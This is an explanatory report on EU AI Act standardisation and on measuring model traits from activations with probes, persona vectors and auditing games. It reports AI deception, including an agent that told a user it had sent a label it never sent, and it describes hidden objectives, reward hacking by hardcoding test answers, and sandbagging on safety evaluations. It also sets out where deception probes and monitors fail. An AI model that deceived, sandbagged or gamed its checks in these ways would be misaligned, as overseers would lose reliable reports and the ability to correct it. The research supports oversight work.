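The process starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations made up of national standards bodies. They may accept or refuse it. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, to draft the standards. Experts join through their national bodies. In slides included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat reported participants from more than 20 countries. They came from companies, universities, consumer groups and other organisations, and had to agree on the text.

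The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't write any of the text or vote. A mature draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.

Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the original request. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An annex to each standard lists the legal requirements its clauses cover, so a company can see how far the presumption extends. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

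### What the Commission has asked for

The current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a request from May 2023. It lists ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after sale) and conformity assessment. All ten correspond to articles on high-risk systems.

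The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, confirmed in its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the earlier request "excludes obligations for general-purpose AI models", although the standards should still work for high-risk systems that have such a model as a component. That makes a compulsory internal measurement unlikely, because a company that builds recruitment software on a rented model normally sees only the model's outputs and could not run a probe even if a standard required it.

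Only one of the requested standards is known to have completed the process. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, including who tests a system, when, and what records they keep, so a company could follow such a standard perfectly and still use a test that measures the wrong thing.

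The standards that deal more directly with testing are further behind:

- Risk management (prEN 18228; "prEN" marks a draft). JTC 21 finalised a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), a bulletin from the European Trade Union Confederation. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité that already lists EN 18286 as published still has this one under development.
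- Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2). In early 2026 this was a working draft that had not reached public enquiry, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reported.
- Conformity assessment. The secretariat's slides list a framework among the main standards in preparation. JTC 21 has published a technical report on the subject, but the JRC notes that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

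None of this applies to Article 55. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for models, and none appears in the secretariat's slides or among the drafts that Nannini and colleagues list. So no standard yet gives internal or behavioural evidence any legal effect for general-purpose models.

This is unlikely to change soon. The first reference, for a management standard, came 41 months after the first request. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would lead to a reference in mid-2030. A standard for measuring deceptiveness would probably take longer, since the experts would first have to agree on how to define deceptiveness.

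### Two meanings of "state of the art"

The 2025 request also requires standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing compliance. Standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. The definition "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage".

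The Code also uses the phrase "state of the art", but to mean the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A probe that several laboratories had recently shown to work might therefore count as state of the art under the Code and still be too experimental for a standard. Each meaning seems reasonable for its own document, because signatories can revise a method every few months, while systems that followed a mistaken standard would be presumed to conform until somebody amended the standard.

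If the Commission copied the 2025 definition into its request for a standard for models, the standard that replaced the Code could omit internal methods that the AI Office had by then come to expect from signatories. A provider following the standard could stop using its probes and be in a stronger legal position than before. The Commission could avoid this by using a different definition in its request, or by asking for a standard that specifies the required results but not the method.

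The request gives some support to that last option by describing harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". Similarly, the JRC wants standards to set general requirements for providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective. It does not expect standards to prescribe accuracy metrics for every system. A provider could defend a trait score under such requirements, but it would have to make the whole case itself.

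### Explainability and testing documents

Most published documents that mention a model's internals come from ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. These documents are voluntary, and JTC 21 can adopt them only where they fit the Act. The best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, has different goals and definitions from the Act. The European Commission therefore rejected it as a basis for compliance, which is partly why EN 18286 exists.

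ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models, is meant to describe methods that help audiences such as users and policymakers understand a system's behaviour and outputs, and to identify which methods suit which purpose. Explaining why a system rejected a loan application is a different task from certifying that a model has a low level of some trait. A regulator would need at least an error rate for a trait score, but a method can give a satisfying explanation even if nobody knows its error rate.

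ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies general software-testing standards to AI systems. An older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), is more relevant because it discusses "white-box" testing of neural networks, including neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. Coverage is measured inside the model, but it indicates how thorough the tests were, and even full coverage would not show that the model is honest.

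Nannini and colleagues list several supporting documents for the European standards, including drafts on logging and on evaluating language systems. The most useful one for a probe may be ISO/IEC 4213, which covers how to measure performance on classification and similar tasks. A probe is a classifier, so a provider could report its missed cases and false alarms as it would for a spam filter. This would make probe results easier to compare, but it would not show that the test data were labelled correctly.

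The European drafts may contain more, but few people outside the committee can check because all ongoing projects are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Nannini and colleagues describe most of them only by their public scope. Interpretability is most likely to appear under human oversight. The JRC's examples of oversight measures include "highly technical measures to enhance understanding of system decisions", alongside user interfaces and staff training.

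### What a testing laboratory would ask

Other industries usually use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, to decide when to trust a measurement. Laboratories that test drinking water or building materials use it to gain accreditation. Article 55 does not require it, but people who write standards tend to think in its terms, and four of its requirements are especially relevant to a trait score.

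A laboratory that develops its own method must validate it, which means showing that it is fit for a particular use. So if researchers validated a deception probe on short answers to factual questions, they would have to validate it again before applying it to an agent that writes software for six hours.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its results and account for every significant source of it. Suppose a probe catches 180 of 200 deceptive answers in a test set. Its detection rate is 90 percent, and the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 86 to 94 percent. That interval reflects only the choice of those 200 answers. The rate might fall to 75 percent if the researchers trained the probe on different examples or read a different layer, so a provider that reported only the sampling interval would understate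 the uncertainty.

Traceability is the hardest requirement to meet. A shop's scales are traceable because an unbroken chain of calibrations links them to the kilogram, but deceptiveness has no such unit. For quantities like this, the standard lets a laboratory trace its results to a certified reference material or to a clearly described method that others accept. Metal hardness, for example, is defined by its test procedure, in which engineers press a specified tip into the metal with a specified force. They check their machines against reference blocks.

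A trait score might become a measurement like hardness, with model organisms serving as the reference blocks. But hardness numbers are useful because engineers know how they relate to strength and wear. Without similar knowledge of how a trait score relates to a model's conduct, laboratories could agree closely on the score and still have little to tell a regulator.

Finally, laboratories must compare their results with other laboratories' results where they can. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and checks whether their results match. For trait scores, the organiser could take a model whose weights are public, train a hidden flaw into some copies, and ask each team which copies have it. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because teams that trained their probes on the same poor dataset would probably make the same mistakes.

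Many behavioural tests would also do badly by these criteria. Benchmark scores often come without a full account of their uncertainty, and hacking skill has no unit of measurement either. But benchmark scores are easier to compare between laboratories than interpretability measurements are.

### What a standard for a probe would have to fix

Since each model normally needs its own probe, a standard would have to prescribe how to build and check one. At a minimum, it would need to fix:

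- a definition of the trait that people can apply to a transcript and agree on, including whether role-play or an honest mistake counts;
- rules for collecting the examples that train the probe, and separate examples that test it;
- a procedure for choosing the layer and the tokens to read, and for combining many token scores into one;
- a threshold, which the provider sets before it sees the results for the model under assessment;
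- a minimum detection rate and a maximum rate of false alarms on reference models with known flaws;
- the events after which a validation lapses, such as further training of the model.

Some of these technical details could decide the result. If the standard averaged the scores over a whole answer, one deceptive sentence in a long, otherwise honest report would barely change the average. If it took the highest score instead, long answers would tend to score as more deceptive than short ones because they contain more tokens.

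The definition would be harder still, because it requires judging which conduct matters. A company whose product plays fictional characters would want role-play excluded, but a safety researcher might worry that a model could use role-play as cover.

A purely performance-based standard could avoid some of these disputes. It might require a provider to find, for example, 95 percent of planted flaws by any method, with no more than a set rate of false alarms. The same requirement would apply to probes, interviews, disguised tests and fine-tuning. This seems the better design while the science is still changing, but the results would depend heavily on the reference models in which the flaws are planted. If the planted flaws were easier to detect than natural ones, the results would overstate how well every method works.

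### Who gets to see the drafting

Settling those details would affect companies and the public, and JTC 21 makes such choices largely in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the committee does not publish its membership or minutes and that large technology companies dominate it. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

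The Commission had told the group that it could not share the minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. It also said it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations, which is a little surprising because its officials attend many of the meetings. On the question of balance, it replied that the number of civil society experts was exceptionally high for a standards process.

The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing the finished texts. It has not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more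 transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

Closed drafting does less harm when experts already agree on how to test something, as they do for plug sockets. Experts still disagree about whether trait scoring works at all, and many of those with practical experience of frontier models work for the companies that the standard would bind. A company could argue for a threshold that its own model happens to pass, and outsiders reading the finished text would see the threshold but not the argument for it.

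The Code was drafted more openly, so anyone can compare the versions and see that the portability requirement disappeared. If JTC 21 dropped a similar clause before public enquiry, researchers outside the committee would probably never know it had existed.

Public enquiry is a safeguard that researchers could use to test a proposed protocol and report where it failed. But it comes late, and time pressure has already weakened the stage after it. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that those drafts can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. Leaders of several of the projects objected and asked to reinstate the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven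 process* (2025).

The rules on European standardisation may change before anyone drafts a standard for models. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012.

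## How does a probe turn a model's activations into a trait score?

A probe computes a trait score with a short calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. Most of the judgement goes into choices that a standard would have to specify, such as the training examples, the layer and the threshold.

### From a token to an activation

A language model splits its input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, with roughly 4,000 entries in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each list passes through a stack of layers (32 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 80 in a 70-billion-parameter one), and each layer adds something to the numbers. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so by the later layers the list for the last word of a question can reflect the whole question.

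*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a token's activation at a given layer as the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the layers have added so far.

A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, but the whole list gives the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. For many concepts, the points for texts that contain the concept lie mostly to one side of the points for texts that don't. A probe measures how far a point lies in that direction. Some concepts don't separate the points this way, and a simple probe will miss them.

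### Building the probe

To measure sycophancy, a provider first needs examples with and without the trait, such as replies that accept a user's false claim and replies that correct it. The two groups should differ in as little else as possible. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. It compares cases where a model gave in with cases where it kept its answer to the same trivia question. If the questions had differed between the groups, the probe might have separated hard questions from easy ones.

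The provider then runs the model on the examples and records its activations. It can read them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or across the tokens of the reply. It also has to choose which layer to read. In each of three models, Sadeghi and Becker picked a layer a little before the middle, and it did almost as well as the best of the ten depths they tried.

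The commonest kind of probe is a logistic one, which uses this formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds the results. The constant b shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the shifted total z = w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, with p = 0.5 when z is zero. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the examples with the trait and close to 0 for the others.

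A simpler method needs no training. It subtracts one group's average activation from the other's:

v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

score = (h·v) / |v|

The list v points from the average example without the trait to the average example with it. Its length, |v|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is the projection of h on v, or how far h extends in that direction. This method ignores how widely the examples scatter within each group. A logistic probe can give less weight to directions in which they scatter a lot, so it often detects a trait better.

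A reply has many tokens, so the provider must also pool their scores into one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The probe they selected slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average.

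Finally, the provider tests the probe on separate data, because a probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can fit those examples perfectly by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a case with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. The researchers kept the test data separate, and they also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer to see how well the probe would do by chance.

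A small case study in *Undercurrent* (2026) shows the whole process. Researchers took 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing. They trained probes on five layers of GPT-2, a small, old model, in about four minutes each on a laptop. The probe on layer 6 scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025, below the threshold of 0.5, so the model could reply. It scored an insult at 0.991, and the software stopped the reply after one token.

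### An example with three numbers

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose a model writes two sycophantic replies with average activations of (5, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 4), and two honest ones with (1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, 1). The sycophantic mean is (4, 2, 3) and the honest mean is (2, 1, 1). Subtracting the honest mean from the sycophantic mean gives v = (2, 1, 2), which has a length of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

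The model writes a new reply of three tokens, with activations (2, 0, 1), (4, 1, 1) and (6, 2, 4). Their average is (4, 1, 2). The projection of this average on v is (4×2 + 1×1 + 2×2) / 3 = 13/3, or about 4.33. If the provider has set the threshold at 4, the provider flags the reply as sycophantic.

For the logistic version, suppose training produced w = (1, 0.5, 1) and b = −6. The total for the new reply is 4 + 0.5 + 2 − 6 = 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62.

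| Reply | Activation | Projection on v | Logistic p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic 1 | (5, 3, 2) | 5.67 | 0.92 |
| Sycophantic 2 | (3, 1, 4) | 5.00 | 0.82 |
| Honest 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| Honest 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 3.33 | 0.27 |
| New reply | (4, 1, 2) | 4.33 | 0.62 |

The two methods agree here because w points in the same direction as v, and a p of 0.5 corresponds to a projection of 4. With real data they usually differ somewhat. The score also depends on the choice of pooling. The last token has a projection of 7.33, so a provider that kept the highest token score would report a much larger number. It would also need a higher threshold, because honest replies would score higher too.

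Raw projections can't be compared directly across models because the scale of activations differs from model to model. Sadeghi and Becker found that the variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and several thousand in a Gemma model. A projection of 4.33 could be enormous in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model.

### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose the provider tests its probe on 100 new sycophantic replies and 100 new honest ones. At a threshold of 4, the probe flags 90 of the sycophantic replies and 10 of the honest ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of sycophantic replies it flags, is 90 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest replies it flags, is 10 percent. Raising the threshold to 4.5 might lower these rates to 80 and 4 percent, and the probe would then no longer flag the new reply in the example.

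These rates can mislead when the trait is rare. If 1 percent of 10,000 replies are sycophantic, the probe flags 90 of those 100 but also 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data and penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, which makes sense for a product whose users are mostly harmless.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a probe's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The GPT-2 toxicity probes had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85, so they would rank a toxic comment below a harmless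 one about one time in six.

A provider that reports only AUROC leaves out the error rates at its chosen threshold, which a regulator needs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to detect from a model's activations whether fine-tuning had made it broadly misaligned. Two of the methods had the same AUROC, 0.939. At the thresholds used, one missed 3.7 percent of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 25.5 percent of the safe ones, while the other missed 18.9 percent and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent, so the two would suit quite different uses.

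### Steering as a test

A probe can work by detecting something that merely accompanies the trait. Steering is an experiment that tests whether the direction affects what the model does. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of v to its activations:

h → h + αv

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If the direction influences sycophancy, the replies should become more sycophantic as α rises. A strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with those from random directions and check that the text still makes sense.

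The direction that detects a trait best is often not the one that changes it best. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from the difference of means to one adjusted for scatter, while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. There may also be no single best detector. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two directions that both separated real from fake examples almost perfectly, though they were about 83 degrees apart.

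Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour fades. Aamir and Bin Adil decided in advance that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to count as usable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction reached 0.778, and removing it cut the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction reached 0.710, but removing it had no detectable effect. They conclude that a better probe is more likely to identify something the model uses, which is plausible, but they removed directions from only three models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which studies attempts to make models admit that they used a hint, reports no relationship between a probe's AUROC and the effect of steering.

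A direction that fails this steering test can still be a good detector, just as smoke is good evidence of a fire without causing it. But passing the test makes it less likely that the probe has picked up a coincidental pattern in its training examples.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated most of these steps with a pipeline that needs little more than a written description of the trait. A persona vector is a difference between mean activations. They worked with three main traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and small open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

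*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. The model answers 20 questions under each of five instructions to show the trait, which gives 100 replies. It also answers under instructions to do the opposite. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and an "evil" reply advises keeping the cash. A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the pipeline discards replies that fail on either. It then averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply and subtracts one group's mean from the other's.

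Chen and colleagues confirmed by steering that the vectors affect behaviour. Their most relevant result for a regulator is that the distance fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait, as *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) recounts. They also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors before fine-tuning, to flag datasets that might cause problems.

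A projection can also give some warning within a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods to find a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from the other roles it can play. They had a model take on one of 275 roles, measured where its first reply fell along this direction, and then asked it for something harmful. The further the first reply was from the usual character, the more often the model complied. The correlations were moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and leave most of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the usual character, but the model was more likely to comply when playing the demon.

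Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found usable persona vectors after 0.22 percent of a model's initial training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the pipeline to 53 traits in two models. It failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples, so they had to use a vector from a fine-tuned copy. A provider could face the same problem with any model that has thorough safety training, and would then have to show that the copy's vector suits the original model.

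Nghiem and colleagues followed four models through fine-tuning and scored each saved version on seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They fed the scores into a statistical model that predicted how misaligned each version was. This predictor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones, while an "evil" persona vector alone wrongly flagged 25.5 percent. When they applied the same kind of predictor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, it missed every dangerous version. After recalibration, it missed 16.4 percent.

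Villegas-Suarez and colleagues dispute how well persona vectors can screen training data. For each of 12 facts, they fine-tuned a model on two datasets that presented a false version. One dataset came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other from a description of a world where it was true. The first made the model more misaligned on unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the persona vectors gave both datasets similar scores. The scores seemed to reflect that the data was false but not how much harm it would do. This is less of a problem for measuring a model after training. In a separate experiment, as the training answers became more wrong, both the models' shift along the dishonesty vector and their misalignment grew.

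Different kinds of fine-tuning may also not change a model's activations in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 32-billion-parameter model. Training a small add-on with insecure code moved the model towards a misaligned persona, but training all the model's weights on the same data did not. Nghiem and colleagues, however, found that the two kinds of training moved their smaller models in nearly the same direction. The results may differ because of model size or the choice of directions. Until somebody settles the question, a provider should validate a persona vector on the kind of training it uses.

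### From one reply to a whole model

Each of these calculations starts from a particular text, so a score such as 4.33 describes only one reply. A Model Report is about a model, so the provider has to average scores over many prompts, and the result depends on which prompts the provider chooses.

Lu and colleagues found that, in simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on their axis. Requests for help with code or editing kept the models close to their usual character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own nature pushed them away from it.

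Suppose a model's sycophancy score averages 2.5 on coding prompts and 5 in emotional conversations. A test set with 90 percent coding prompts and 10 percent emotional conversations gives an average of 2.75, and an even split gives 3.75. Both averages are correct, so a provider could report whichever it preferred. An average can also hide rare failures. If one reply in a thousand scores 10 and the rest score 2, the mean is 2.008. A regulator would want the prompts, their proportions and the highest scores as well as the mean.

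One response is to use prompts unrelated to the trait. Nghiem and colleagues ran the same 115 neutral prompts through every version of a model and reported the change from the original. This removes much of the problem when comparing versions, but other effects of training remain. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of a model, each trained to have a different trait. About half of the average shift in activations was shared by all of them, apparently as a general effect of fine-tuning. A provider that found its model had moved towards "evil" would therefore need to compare it with a version trained on harmless data.

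Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried to produce an absolute score for a model. They locate its neutral replies on the line between replies with and without the trait:

c = ((mean(h neutral) − mean(h without trait))·v) / (v·v)

In the three-number example, if the neutral mean is (3, 1, 1.5), then c is 3/9, so the model sits a third of the way along. Ma and colleagues convert this into a score out of 100 using a second language model that grades the text. If the grader averages 10 for replies without the trait and 85 for replies with it, the model's score is 10 + (85 − 10)/3 = 35. They found this score more stable than personality questionnaires when they reworded the prompts. But the scale comes from graded text, so the score is only partly evidence about the model's internals, and it still depends on the questions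 they asked.

### Other ways to read activations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need researchers to name a trait in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of "features" out of a large set. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then give it a label such as "flattery". This can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but the label is an interpretation and may fit badly.

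The two methods can be combined. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a probe that picks the features that differ most between two groups of examples and learns weights only for those. Sparse autoencoders do not always help. In the comparison by Nghiem and colleagues, they missed 31.8 to 41.9 percent of the dangerous versions, though they had very few features (256).

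A verbal readout feeds activations into a language model trained to describe them in words. An evaluator can ask an open question, such as whether the model under test is hiding something, and get an answer in plain English, which is easier for an official to read than a projection of 4.33. But the describing model can produce false answers, as any language model can, so someone has to test it on cases where the truth is known.

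## What have internal measurements shown about language models so far?

Researchers have put a lot of work into scoring deception from a model's activations, and the results depend heavily on the kind of deception they test. They have also tried interpretability tools on models with planted flaws, where they can check the results against the known flaws. AI companies have begun to publish internal measurements when they release a model.

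### Deception probes

Much of this work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train it. Researchers give a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a logistic probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data might include activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the sentence true or false. The aim is to detect the intention to deceive, regardless of the statement.

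The original tests were much more realistic than the training data. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96, so it nearly always ranked a deceptive reply above an honest one.

Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied the recipe to ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google. They also replaced the general instruction to be deceptive with instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table gives AUROCs for the general probe and the best specialised probe.

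| Test data | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a game, on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about a known fact | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The general probe was barely better than guessing at detecting sandbagging, one of the behaviors it had detected well in 2025. It was worse than guessing at detecting lies under pressure, because it usually scored the honest reply higher than the lie.

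The right-hand column overstates how well a provider could do, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the specialised probes on each dataset and reported the best result. A provider can't do that if it doesn't know what sort of lie it is looking for. The best single probe they could pick in advance averaged 0.721. But when they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations contain a usable signal in most of these cases, but finding it seems to require examples of the same kind of deception.

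Agents are a harder case, and closer to what providers now sell. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 477 tasks in which an agent does everyday jobs like email and shopping under pressure, such as a broken tool or a threat to its future use. They compared what the agent told the user with the log of its actions. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet but could not read the attachment. It wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

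Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for outright false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which would look excellent in a Model Report, but it missed many deceptive runs when false alarms were kept low. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of honest runs, it caught 56.8 percent of deceptive ones. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. If 1 percent of an agent's reports contained a false claim, the stricter threshold would raise about five false alarms for each deceptive report caught, and the looser one between three and four.

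It's also debatable whether this is internal evidence about the agents. Zhang and colleagues collected transcripts from nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and replayed them through a different, open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations the probe read. Anything the probe detected must therefore have been present in the text, and the result is better evidence of how well a second model can detect a false report than of what happened inside the first. The method is convenient for an outside evaluator, who would need only the transcripts, but a provider would be misdescribing the result if it called it a measurement of its own model's internals.

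### Searching for a hidden objective

A probe detects a property that researchers have specified in advance, but an auditor often has to find out whether anything is wrong with a model and, if so, what. Researchers study this task with auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group has to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting the way training scores a model instead of doing the task properly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. That was encouraging, but results from four teams can't show how much any one tool contributed, and nobody can play the game again once they know the answer.

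Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. They also trained each version not to confess. The auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a version and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this process 16 times for each combination of version and tool set.

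With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools were behavioural. Success rose to 58.0 percent when a second model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2 percent when the target was made to write the user's next message, and 51.6 percent when the auditor supplied the first words of the target's reply.

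The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, verbal readouts and steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the versions with the more effective training against confessing. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3 percent overall, because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

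Some individual cases look better for interpretability. One version was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor caught this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with a verbal readout. But with either of two behavioural tools, it caught the behaviour in 15. For the version that praised Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped. Making the model write the user's messages exposed that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, and the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

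These numbers depend partly on how well the auditor used its tools. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it may narrow as agents improve, and the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the models of late 2026. However, fine-tuning a model to have one narrow quirk tends to leave traces in its activations that are fairly easy to find, so a flaw that arose naturally could be harder to detect with internal tools than these were.

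Some methods called "behavioural" also need more access than an ordinary chat product gives. The tools that worked best here involve writing the first words of the model's reply or dropping the chat format, which such a product doesn't allow. An evaluator would need the provider's cooperation to use them, though less than for reading the model's activations.

### Detecting sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the game most relevant to the Code's duty to minimise sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. A blue team had to identify those two. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but could not train the models.

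It classified one of the five models correctly. It labeled each of the three harmless models as sandbagging with more than 90 percent confidence, and the only model it rated fit to deploy underperformed on nearly every test.

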